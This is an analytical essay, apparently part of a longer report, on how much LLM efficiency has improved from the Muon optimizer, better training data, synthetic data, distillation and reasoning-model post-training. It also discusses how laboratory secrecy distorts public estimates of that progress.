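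Larger models required changes. In 2025, Moonshot AI trained Moonlight with Muon, a mixture-of-experts model that, according to *MuonAll* (2025), has 16 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and saw 5.7 trillion tokens. *AdaMuon* (2025) describes two difficulties. Muon's weights could grow too large for the 16-bit numbers used in training, and Muon and AdamW needed separate learning rates. Moonshot AI added weight decay to keep the weights small, and multiplied each update by

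$$0.2\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$$

for a matrix with $n$ rows and $m$ columns. The typical entry of an orthogonalized matrix is $1/\sqrt{\max(n,m)}$, so the scaling brings it to 0.2, about the size of a typical AdamW update. Developers can then keep the settings they tuned for AdamW.

Attention scores could also grow without limit during training. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI therefore used MuonClip, which shrinks the query and key weights whenever the scores get too high. DeepSeek didn't need this fix for V4, because V4 already normalizes its queries and keys. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company used Muon for most of the model, with ten Newton–Schulz passes instead of five. The last two passes use different constants, which bring the singular values very close to 1.

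Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5 and GLM-5 and Arcee's 400-billion-weight Trinity also use Muon. PyTorch, a widely used software library for training neural networks, now includes it, with Moonshot AI's scaling as an option. Adoption on this scale is good evidence that Muon works in large models, since a failed training run would be very expensive, but we can infer little from it about how much compute Muon saves.

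### How large is the gain?

In the best-known comparison, Moonshot AI reported with Moonlight that Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about half the training. Wen and colleagues object that the comparison used the same learning rate and weight decay for both optimizers and covered only training runs of about 20 tokens per weight.

They ran their own comparison of 11 optimizers in models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, trained on one to eight times the text that the 2022 recipe suggests. For each optimizer, they changed one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this in full only for smaller models and extrapolated the best settings for the largest. They then calculated how much text AdamW would need to match the loss each of the other optimizers reached.

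No optimizer tested was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW. Muon and the other matrix-based methods were about 1.3 times as fast below 520 million weights, but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. At that size, Muon's average benchmark score was no better than AdamW's (66.98% against 67.15%). A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion weights with 20 tokens per weight.

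In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models with up to 720 million weights and ranked the optimizers differently. AdEMAMix, which adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW, and MARS, which reduces the noise in the updates, performed best in their largest models. Muon with weight decay performed consistently in every setup, and AdamW narrowed the gap to several other optimizers in longer runs. Pagliardini also led the development of AdEMAMix, so an independent test of its lead would be welcome. Wen and colleagues attribute the disagreement to Semenov's smaller batches, which favour methods that reduce noise, and to lower learning rates in the larger models.

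*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) reports losses that suggest a larger gain from Muon. At 20 tokens per weight, the loss was 2.943 with AdamW and 2.895 with Muon. Training on eight times as much text lowered AdamW's loss to 2.801. Muon's advantage was about a third of that improvement, so AdamW would have needed roughly 1.7 to 2 times as much text to match it. But both optimizers used the same peak learning rate, as in the Moonlight comparison, and AdamW might have done better with a different one.

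The result also depends on whether researchers compare optimizers on equal text or equal training time. Akhtar, Nounou and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Actually Win?*, tried 23 settings each for AdamW and Muon in language models of 18 and 34 million weights. With equal amounts of text, Muon's final loss was 5% and 7% lower than AdamW's in the two models. With equal time, AdamW did better, because Muon processed text less than half as fast. These models were trained with 4,096 tokens per batch, and at that size Muon's extra arithmetic takes up a large share of the training time, so the equal-time result is no guide to large training runs.

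In the largest comparison, Khona and colleagues at Nvidia trained a model with 30 billion weights (3 billion active) on 3 trillion tokens, and another with 72 billion weights (8 billion active) on 1 trillion. The table shows scores in percent. Muon and AdamW used the same batch size for the smaller model, but Muon's batch size was twice AdamW's for the larger one.

| Benchmark | Muon, 30 billion | AdamW, 30 billion | Muon, 72 billion | AdamW, 72 billion |
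|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 58.2 | 54.5 | 59.6 | 57.5 |
| Programming (average of 4) | 62.2 | 62.2 | 63.5 | 59.0 |
| Mathematics (average of 2) | 82.5 | 79.7 | 80.8 | 84.0 |
| Common sense (average of 4) | 82.4 | 81.9 | 83.3 | 82.7 |

Muon also had the lower training loss in both models. This counts against the prediction that Muon's advantage disappears around 7 billion weights, but doesn't refute it. The Nvidia models were trained on 125 and 1,000 tokens per active weight, and Wen and colleagues had found that the advantage of matrix-based methods grows with the amount of text. Khona and colleagues reused AdamW's learning rate for Muon by matching the size of the updates, rather than searching for the best rate for each, so better tuning could move the result in either direction. They do not convert the difference in loss into compute saved.

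The clearest benefit of Muon and SOAP in the Nvidia experiments was that they still trained well with up to 100 million tokens per batch, while AdamW got worse as batches grew. At that size, a run of 1 trillion tokens takes 10,000 steps instead of 40,000, so a developer with enough chips can finish sooner. Compute-equivalent gain doesn't include this time saving.

The best-supported estimate of the gain is 1.1× to 1.4× for small models, and nobody has published an equally careful measurement for large ones. Even a 2× gain would be modest for the ten years between Adam and Muon. It would average 7% a year, and a 1.1× gain would average 1%, while Ho and colleagues estimate a 2.8-fold yearly gain from all sources together.

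### Fished out or badly searched?

The long pause does look like fishing-out for optimizers that treat each weight separately. Wen and colleagues tuned these methods and AdamW equally, and found an average speedup over AdamW of less than 1.2×. Years of work on such optimizers had apparently left little to find. AdEMAMix, which Wen and colleagues did not test, may be an exception.

Muon is harder to explain this way because its main ingredients were old. Shampoo had been public since 2018. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and colleagues orthogonalized gradients and then applied momentum, but well-tuned SGD still beat their method. Muon applies momentum first, then orthogonalizes with a faster approximation. Testing it took little compute. A half-hour contest run on eight H100 chips costs about $13 at the rate Karpathy paid to match GPT-2. Such runs would have cost more on older chips, but large laboratories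 could have afforded many of them years earlier.

Changing conditions explain only part of the delay. Matrix-based methods were a poor choice while batches were small, but Kaplan's team was already using half a million tokens per batch in 2020. With batches that large and a model width of 1,600, Muon would have added about 1.5% to the computation. A more serious obstacle was that developers usually split each matrix across many chips, while Muon requires the whole matrix in one calculation. Nvidia had to write a new system that assigns complete layers to different chips.

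Bad tuning probably did more to slow the search, since it hides real gains as well as producing false ones. Semenov and colleagues found that the original Muon, without weight decay on its matrices, did worse than AdamW when training small models with small batches. A team that tried only that version could reasonably have given up on Muon. Akhtar and colleagues calculated that a setting picked at random from their candidates left Muon, on average, 13.7% short of its best result, compared with 7.5% for AdamW. A quick trial is therefore likely to make a new optimizer look worse than it is. After so many exaggerated claims, laboratories also had little reason to take new ones seriously.

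Reliable comparisons are also much more expensive than single trials. Semenov and colleagues used about 30,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $90,000 at the same price per GPU-hour. That is a lot for a university group, but not for a company that spends millions on one training run, so high costs can explain the weak academic evidence better than they explain why the companies stayed with AdamW.

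Muon therefore rules out the strongest form of the fishing-out claim, that nothing worthwhile was left. It doesn't show that good optimizers are as easy to find as they were in 2014, because we would also expect one modest gain after ten years of work if gains were getting harder to find. The two explanations are easier to tell apart in the years after Muon, because if poor testing had hidden a backlog of good ideas, better tests should uncover several separate gains in quick succession.

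So far there is little sign of a large backlog. Khona and colleagues list ten variants of Muon, and their improved version of SOAP beat Muon only slightly. In tests by Wen and colleagues, matrix-based methods with different rules all gave about the same 1.3× speedup in small models, which suggests that they capture the same gain. AdEMAMix is a better candidate for a separate gain, because it changes how the optimizer weights past gradients and isn't matrix-based. If its benefit survives independent tuning and adds to Muon's, the case that optimizers were under-searched will be much stronger.

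## How much of the gain came from data and post-training

Optimizers and architecture belong to the model recipe, which is everything in pretraining except the data and the amount of compute. Developers have also changed the training data. In most estimates of progress, "algorithmic" gains are whatever remains after subtracting the effect of compute, so they include gains from better data.

### The case that data did most of it

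In August 2025 an AI researcher argued that data explains a large part of this remainder, and probably most of it. Epoch AI calls the researcher's case the best argument it knows of for this view. The main example is Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025), which has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 (2023) but performs far better. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on lightly filtered web pages. Alibaba used a larger dataset that included a lot of synthetic mathematics, code and questions, similar to benchmark tasks.

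The researcher also points to spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell human-written training examples, each had revenue of about $1 billion, mostly from AI laboratories. Core methods barely changed between 2022 and 2024, but the researcher concedes that by 2025 developers were adopting larger changes, such as DeepSeek's compressed attention, Muon and reinforcement learning. Algorithms might therefore contribute more as the easy improvements to data run out.

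Comparing Qwen3 with Llama 2 is a poor way to measure the gain from data and post-training, because Qwen3 was trained on more text, which takes more compute for a model of the same size. The researcher relied on experience rather than measurements, and expected Llama 2 to remain better at things nobody tests, such as recalling obscure forum posts from 2008. The benefit of the newer data therefore depends on the test.

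Other comparisons between finished models are just as ambiguous. DeepMind's Gopher (2021) matched two open model families from 2023 on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, using about a tenth of their compute. A comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* takes this as a sign of unpublished methods. Byrnes replied that DeepMind had about 20 times as much text from books, and that either explanation could be right. Separating the two would require training both old and new recipes on both old and new data.

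### Yearly recipes crossed with yearly data

In September 2026, two researchers chose one open model recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The first collection, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, comes from scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

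They trained models at five compute budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. At each budget they tried several model sizes and used the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same collection. Every model had the same tokenizer and read up to 2,048 tokens at a time. They compared the results by average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because loss favours models whose training text resembles the test text. They calculated each compute-equivalent gain from the least compute the newer recipe or collection needed to reach a reference score.

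| What changed from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at $10^{19}$ FLOP | Gain per year (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0× | 1.51× (1.45–1.57) |
| Model recipe | 3.7× | 1.24× (1.19–1.29) |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |

The 15× is the yearly rate of 1.57 compounded over six years.

The recipe's 24% a year lies between the 17% implied by Gundlach and colleagues' breakdown and Byrnes's guess of 30%. But it excludes any gain from mixture of experts, because OLMo-2 is a dense model. By the formula of Tian and colleagues, a model that runs 3.1% of its experts would be about 3.6 times as efficient at this scale. If that gain multiplied fully with the rest, the recipe's total gain would be 13×, slightly more than the gain from data. The experiment also leaves out better tokenizers and more efficient inference.

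### Why 12.0 and 3.7 do not make 44

Together, the newest recipe and data save a factor of 15 in compute. If the two gains multiplied, they would save a factor of 44. Yet the researchers describe the effects as mostly independent. They trained all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP and fitted a formula that adds separate points for the recipe and the data, which explained 88% of the variation in scores.

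Scores can add without compute gains multiplying. Here is an invented example that reproduces the measured gains:

| Recipe and data | Score at $10^{19}$ FLOP | Points added by ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Old recipe, old data | 40 | 2.1 |
| New recipe, old data | 42 | 3.5 |
| Old recipe, new data | 45 | 4.6 |
| New recipe, new data | 47 | 6.0 |

The new recipe adds 2 points, the new data 5, and both together 7. The slopes add in the same way, so the points add up exactly at every budget. If a combination is $\Delta$ points ahead of the old one and gains $m$ points per tenfold increase in compute, it can match the old score with less compute by a factor of

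$$\text{gain} = 10^{\Delta/m}$$

The gains are $10^{2/3.5} = 3.7$ for the recipe, $10^{5/4.6} = 12$ for the data and $10^{7/6.0} = 15$ for both. If the slopes were equal, the exponents would add and the gains would multiply. Here the slopes differ because both improvements are worth more points at larger scale. The new data alone matches the old score at about $8 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, where the new recipe adds only half a point instead of 2. The gap between the combined gain and the product of the separate gains would then be another effect of scale-dependent gains.

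The real cause could be different. The grid had only one training run per combination, and the unexplained 12% includes both noise and real interactions, which might be largest for the newest pair. Noise in the joint estimate is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a 44-fold gain would require 1.88× a year, far above the measured range. But the researchers expect the uncertainty about recipes to be larger than their ranges show, because they could tune only the learning rate, and only to a limited extent.

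The shortfall makes it harder to give data a definite share of the credit. If both separate gains start from the 2019 pair, a developer who already has the new data saves only a further factor of 1.25 by adopting the new recipe, while one who already has the new recipe saves a factor of about 4 by adopting the new data. Data accounts for more than half of the joint gain in either order, but its share on a logarithmic scale is 92% if it is adopted first and only 52% if it is adopted second.

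The experiment also can't show whether recipe gains have slowed, because the yearly rates are averages and single years are too noisy to use. For example, the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022, did worse than GPT-2's at the largest budget, although it had a lower loss on one collection.

### How filtering works

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) held the model recipe fixed and varied only the data. It started from 240 trillion tokens in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models with 412 million to 6.9 billion weights. Its main score is an average over 22 benchmarks, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

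The first step is to extract the text from each page's code. Replacing Common Crawl's extracted text with a better program's output raised a 1.4-billion-weight model's score from 20.7 to 24.1. Simple rules then remove spam, and another program removes duplicates. Finally, a small classifier scores every remaining document, and only the top 10% stay in the dataset.

The classifier uses only words and pairs of words. Li and colleagues trained it to distinguish random web pages from two kinds of helpful writing: examples of instructions with answers, and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. A 6.9-billion-weight model scored 41.0 with those examples of good text, and 37.5 when they were replaced with Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit. Asking a language model to judge each document worked less well than the classifier, and human ratings of quality were of little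 help.

The most widely quoted result overstates how much the data helped. A model with 7 billion weights, trained on 2.6 trillion tokens, about matched Llama 3 8B on the 53 benchmarks with 6.6 times less compute. But Meta trained Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, far more than the 2022 recipe suggests, and extra text helps a small model less and less. By the corrected scaling law, Llama's additional compute would lower reducible loss by only about 15%. A developer who balanced model size and training data could get the same reduction with 2.5 times the compute.

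A fairer comparison trains the same model with the same code on two filtered collections. The model scored 44.1 after 140 billion tokens of the new collection, but only 41.9 after 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, another well-filtered collection from 2024. FineWeb-Edu would therefore need more than twice as many tokens to match the new collection's score. A 12-fold gain over the much cruder data of 2019 is plausible.

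### Small models, easy questions and a limited stock of text

At 20 tokens per weight, $10^{19}$ FLOP trains a model with about 290 million weights on 5.8 billion tokens. That is less text than OpenWebText contains, so modern collections gained no advantage from their size in the crossed experiment. Strict filtering also did no harm, because no model ran out of good text.

Developers of large models do run out of new text. The AI company Reflection reports in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that it had 13.7 trillion distinct tokens and trained on 23.8 trillion, using its code 2.3 times on average. Filters with standard settings would have removed 80–88% of its curated technical web text, so it built separate filters for mathematics, code and science. When Reflection tests a change on a small model, it shrinks the available data in proportion, so that the model repeats text as often as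 the final one will. Without this step, a filter that discards too much would look good in small tests. The company also found that models with fewer than 500 million active weights were little use for telling which changes help, though Li and colleagues found that models with 400 million weights ranked datasets in much the same order as larger ones.

The gain from data selection depends as much on the choice of test as on scale. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration*, distinguish selection that raises the best performance a model can reach from selection that only gets it there sooner. By their analysis, selection can raise the best performance only if the original training data differs from what the test measures. Otherwise the advantage shrinks as training continues.

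They tested this by selecting 3 billion of 5 billion tokens of mathematical web text for a model with 1.1 billion weights. When the target was more web text of the same kind, the selected data gave average scores of 14.3% to 17.5% on eight mathematics benchmarks, compared with 17.2% for all the data. When the target was worked mathematics problems, with the same pool of text and the same model, selection by the two methods that used the target gave 27.1% and 31.3%.

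Much of the 12-fold gain may be of this second kind, since modern filters favour educational and explanatory writing and the benchmarks consist mostly of questions. The crossed experiment also suggests this. The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and computer code, did worse than the older OpenWebText, probably because such text doesn't help much with everyday multiple-choice questions. The Pile might do better on a programming test. A gain from a better match can be useful and lasting, but the 12-fold figure wouldn't apply to everything a model learns.

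It is unclear whether better data helps larger models less. The researchers who ran the crossed experiment suspect that it does, because a large model has room for mediocre text as well as good text. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reports the opposite for models that handle images and text. At equal answer length, better data raised accuracy by 16.7 percentage points in the model with 1 billion weights, 15.6 in the one with 2 billion and 21.2 in the one with 4 billion. All three sizes are small by current standards, and the models trained on curated data came from Datology, a company that sells data curation.

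### Synthetic data and distillation

Developers who run short of good text can have a model write more. One method is to paraphrase existing documents, for example by turning an article into questions and answers. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* cites two similar figures from other sources: a 7.7-fold speedup in training from one collection of rephrased web pages, and an eightfold saving from FineWeb-Edu's filtering.

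Such gains can leave out a large cost. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), a model with 1.7 billion weights paraphrased text for models with 14 to 600 million weights, and the training totals exclude the compute spent on paraphrasing. *DataOrchestra* (2026) gives a way to count it. A model with $N$ weights that reads $D_{\text{in}}$ tokens and writes $D_{\text{out}}$ uses about

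$$2N(D_{\text{in}} + D_{\text{out}})$$

operations. If each paraphrase is as long as the original, the 1.7-billion-weight model uses 6.8 billion operations per token it writes. Training the 600-million-weight model on that token takes 3.6 billion. Writing the text therefore takes almost twice as much compute as learning from it, and for the smallest model the ratio is 81. For a model with 100 billion weights it would be about 1%, so the omission matters most in the small experiments from which researchers estimate gains.

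Distillation has the same accounting problem. In its classic form, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to every possible token, instead of learning only which token came next. The student minimizes

$$-\sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\,\ln p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. If the teacher gives "door" 40% and "window" 30%, the student learns about both words from one example. Developers can also simply train the student on text the teacher wrote.

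Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 3% of its training compute. That looks like a gain of more than 30×. But somebody had to train BERT first. If a developer trains one teacher and then $n$ students, and compares the total with training $n$ models of the teacher's size, the gain is

$$\frac{n}{1 + 0.03n}$$

The gain is slightly below 1 for a single student model, 7.7 for ten, and approaches 33 only with very many students. A company that already has the teacher model, or can use a competitor's, gets the large gain.

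### What reasoning models gained

The largest recent change in post-training is the reasoning model, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the gain from this change in *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (Epoch AI, August 2025). They fitted an S-shaped curve to the benchmark scores of OpenAI's non-reasoning models at different levels of pretraining compute. They then used the curve to calculate each reasoning model's compute-equivalent gain over the non-reasoning model it probably came from.

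OpenAI's o1 showed a gain of about 9× over GPT-4o on the science test GPQA Diamond. Across mathematics and science benchmarks and two companies' models, the gain was around 10×, ranging from 1× to 100×. The reasoning versions probably took less than 20% more training compute. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed no improvement, and there was little improvement on creative writing or on guessing where a photograph was taken.

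The gain took more computation for every answer. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compares Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the model it was probably built on, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and used the trend to estimate how it would have scored with answers as short as the older model's.

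| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Further points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest problems | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longer answers used 10 to 30 times as many tokens. Ho and Berg had attributed about half of the gain to training and half to longer reasoning, but their version without extended reasoning already wrote two to three times as much as the older model. Ord's correction is sound, but it understates training's contribution, because training also taught the model to use longer answers well. An ordinary model given 30 times the tokens would not have gained as much. Byrnes notes in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that developers can also distil long reasoning into shorter answers, which would eliminate some of the extra tokens.

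Later measurements are less direct. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that reasoning models brought a single jump in performance, then improvement two to three times as fast. It puts the rise on Epoch AI's combined benchmark index at 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A one-time tenfold gain would explain the jump but not the faster improvement afterward. Developers were also increasing reinforcement learning and the compute used per answer, so better methods alone don't explain the faster improvement.

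The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, reports a higher rate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). From 2023 to 2025, the training compute needed to match an existing level of ability fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. The range includes gains from post-training but doesn't separate them from gains from better data or architecture.

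Post-training now takes substantial compute. Reflection pretrained Beam on 6,144 chips in under four weeks, then spent four weeks on reinforcement learning with 10,500 chips of the same type. Reinforcement learning therefore used at least 1.7 times as much chip time as pretraining. Scores kept rising as it continued, with no sign of levelling off, but much of that improvement came from added compute. An estimate that counts only pretraining compute would attribute that part of the improvement to better methods.

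### Did architecture run dry, or was data easier to improve?

Developers could have turned to data because ideas for architecture had run out, or because working on data improved models more for the same effort. The second explanation fits what data and architecture research each require. One training run at the smallest scale in *DataComp-LM* takes 26 hours on one H100 chip, about $80 at the rate Karpathy paid to match GPT-2. The results usually carry over to larger models, and the best-performing classifier is very simple. A new attention design or optimizer, however, often needs special software and may fail only at large scale, as HybridNorm did.

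Data also started from a worse position. In 2019 researchers used Reddit votes to choose web pages for training data, while the transformer already built on years of neural network research. We would therefore expect data to improve faster even if architecture research stayed as productive as ever. The recipe's 1.24× a year is also a real gain, and it excludes one of the main benefits of architecture research, making much larger training runs possible.

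These results do not show that architecture research stayed as productive as before, because the crossed experiment measured the gains but not the effort behind them. If researchers shifted their effort to data, architectures would improve more slowly even if plenty of ideas remained.

The clearer signs of fishing-out are in the data itself. Most of the collections in the crossed experiment are selections from the same web archive, which can only be filtered so far. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that filtering and expert examples draw on knowledge people already have, so data becomes harder to improve once it is better than the best human work. Labelling companies have already moved from ordinary online workers to more expensive credentialed specialists, and OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models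 as training examples.

Forethought adds, however, that data in many areas has been approaching that human limit for some time, and that the limit may matter less than it seems if progress in those areas hasn't slowed. Reinforcement learning offers a partial way around the limit, because a program can check solutions to mathematics and coding problems even when no person has written one down. For work that is harder to check, developers still depend heavily on human experts.

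## What laboratories no longer publish

Outsiders cannot run ablations on methods that a company keeps secret, so the estimates for small refinements and optimizers cover only published ideas. Google published the transformer in 2017, and any competitor could copy it. A similar discovery today might stay inside one company for months or years. People who follow public research would then see fewer advances, even if laboratories were making as many as before.

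### What companies stopped disclosing

In 2020 OpenAI disclosed GPT-3's size and how much text it had learned from. Its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out both, along with the architecture, training compute and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now withhold the number of weights, the amount of training data and the training time for several of their most compute-intensive models. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code and 4 with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

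*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators. The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025. The fall is hard to interpret because 55 of the indicators were new in 2025, only 9 were unchanged, and the list of companies had changed.

The individual scores are better evidence. Four indicators cover basic facts about a model, including its size and architecture. Google, OpenAI, xAI and three other companies met none of the four, and Anthropic met one. Only the five companies that had released their weights described their architecture in detail. Only IBM and Writer disclosed how much compute they had used, including for experiments. The missing compute figures matter as much as the missing architectures, because testing for fishing-out requires a measure of effort. IBM spent $2 million searching for good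 training settings, as much as it spent on the final pretraining run, which suggests how much effort outsiders may be missing.

Google DeepMind has also made it harder for its researchers to publish. In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported new restrictions, including a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher said, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now" (Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025).

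Carlini's *Career Update* (2025), a first-hand account from a month earlier, is consistent with this. He said he was leaving DeepMind after seven years partly because getting papers approved had become considerably more difficult. He works on security, so his experience doesn't show that DeepMind was withholding new architectures. He was moving to Anthropic, which, as he understood it, publishes safety research but not its work on training the best models.

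### How secrecy can look like a slowdown

If laboratories wait longer and longer to publish, published progress appears to slow even when their actual progress is steady. Suppose that laboratories improve efficiency 3-fold every year, and that over two years their publication delay grows from zero to one year. After those two years, their own methods are 9 times as efficient as at the start, but published methods are only 3 times as efficient, so published progress is 1.7× a year. If the delay then stays at one year, published progress returns to 3× a year, and only the latest year of advances remains unpublished.

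Methods that are never published have a more lasting effect. If laboratories go from publishing 80% of their progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, to publishing 20%, the rate of public progress falls from 2.4× a year to 1.25× and stays there. Developers who rely on public methods would then fall behind by another factor of 2.4 each year, or a factor of 14 after three years. A gap that large should be visible in their models' performance.

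Secrecy can also make researchers look less productive than they are. Anyone who compares published ideas with the total research staff of the leading laboratories counts the people who work on secret methods but not what they find. The returns parameter would then seem to fall as secrecy increased.

Ablations leave out secret methods, but estimates based on how well finished models perform include them, since a secret method still raises a model's score. However, these estimates require knowing how much training compute each model used, which outsiders mostly have to guess for closed models.

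### Ideas that reached open models

The 36 innovations in Barnett's catalogue all went into Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024. Sorted by date and by the sector he assigns them, they look like this:

| Year of the innovation | Industry | Universities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2018 | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 2019–2021 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| 2022 | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| 2023 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| 2024 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

The number of adopted ideas has not declined, but this is weak evidence that ideas are still plentiful. The table gives the transformer the same weight as DeepSeek's check that an existing training technique, fill-in-the-middle, worked in its own models. Developers also know and cite their own work best. Six of the eight innovations from 2024 came from the company that used them.

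The list probably undercounts recent ideas from other teams. A developer has to read about a method, test it and build it into its training code before a large run starts, so a good idea that another team published in mid-2024 had little chance of reaching either model. A list based on models from 2026 would probably include more ideas from 2024, but it would still leave out anything that closed laboratories had found and not published.

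The table contains weak evidence of such secrecy. Researchers at Google or OpenAI led the work on 8 of the first 24 innovations, the last of them being grouped-query attention in May 2023. Researchers at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic led none of the next 12. But only five of those 12 came from outside the company that used them, so the absence could easily be chance.

### Measuring private advantages from results

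Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for private methods in the performance of finished models. They collected MMLU-Pro scores for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most were open-weight, and none were reasoning models. They fitted

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = b_0 + b_1\log_{10}C + u_t + v_j + \varepsilon$$

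where $s$ is the score, adjusted for guessing, and $C$ is training compute. The term $u_t$ captures progress that all developers share in a given period, $v_j$ is a fixed advantage for each developer, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains for the individual model. The slope $b_1$ is 0.79, so a developer whose advantage is $v_j$ gets the same benefit as from $10^{v_j/0.79}$ times the compute.

Their main finding is that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They compare the best model of the first year, Llama 2 70B, with the best of the last nine months, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The adjusted score rose from 30% to 85%, which increased the left side of the equation by 2.5. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the developer's advantage 0.3, while the remaining model effect subtracted 1.3.

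This result depends on a guess about GPT-4.5, because OpenAI has not disclosed its training compute. Mertens and colleagues took compute figures for the largest closed models from a website that estimates them. By that website's estimate, GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2. If the estimate were ten times too high, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to 2.1, and the negative model effect would shrink from 1.3 to 0.5. The effect of 1.3 is suspiciously large. Taken literally, it means that GPT-4.5 used its compute about 44 times less effectively than Llama 2, after allowing for differences in developer and date.

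Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the website's estimates, and compute still dominated. But that version also drops many of the large closed models, which are the most likely to contain secret methods.

Away from the frontier, they found large differences between developers. DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers do, and Microsoft gets about 60 times as much. The study's coefficients imply about 10 times for OpenAI and 9 times for Anthropic, but the uncertainty is so large that it's possible neither company has any advantage.

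These differences aren't necessarily secret, because Mertens and colleagues count good datasets and larger "teacher" models as part of a developer's advantage. Microsoft openly described training its small Phi models partly on text written by larger models. The study's example of a small, efficient model is Nvidia's Minitron 4B, which reached a score of 15% with a fiftieth of the compute an early Google model needed. Nvidia made it by cutting down a model with 15 billion weights and retraining it with distillation, and the compute figure appears to cover only the retraining.

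The estimate of shared progress is more relevant to fishing-out. Mertens and colleagues report that shared progress made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. In their estimates, all of that gain came before the last period, with $u_t$ at 0.70 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Zhang and colleagues also found little change on MMLU-Pro, but they used much of the same data, so the two results are not independent.

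Fishing-out would produce a halt in shared progress, but growing secrecy could too, since most of the models came from developers without access to the leading laboratories' private methods. The equation can't distinguish between the two explanations, because it gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period. If OpenAI's lead in methods had doubled every year, the increase would appear in $\varepsilon$ or $u_t$, not in $v_j$. The coefficients are also uncertain enough that a further gain of 1.5× or more could have gone undetected.

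### Amodei's estimate

Few people who know a leading laboratory's unpublished methods have estimated the gains from them. Amodei did in 2025, in a passage that *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes. He wrote that every frontier company regularly finds "compute multipliers", which give the same result for less money. He put small ones at about 1.2×, medium ones at about 2×, and very rare ones at about 10×. His team had estimated a total of 1.68× a year in 2020, and he guessed that the rate had risen to about 4×. If the gains multiply fully, a 4× rate requires two medium multipliers a year or about eight small ones.

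Byrnes suspects double-counting in other cases besides engineers who only restore chip use to its old level. He imagines a company that buys chips able to calculate with less precise numbers, then reworks its training method so that the model tolerates the lower precision, which cuts costs by a factor of 1.3. Amodei might call that a better algorithm, while an outsider would credit the new chips. A reply to Byrnes's post lists the share of chip capacity that large training runs have used: 30% for one in 2019, 46% in 2022, 38–55% in 2024 and 39% in 2025. Even the rise from 30% to 55% adds only about 13% a year, so better use of chips can't account for much of a lasting 4× rate.

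Byrnes also argues that Amodei's claim implies a total gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, which he finds unbelievable. But Amodei was guessing at the current rate, so his claim doesn't imply a total that high. If the rate was 1.68× a year until 2020 and then rose steadily to 4× a year by 2025, the total is about 330×.

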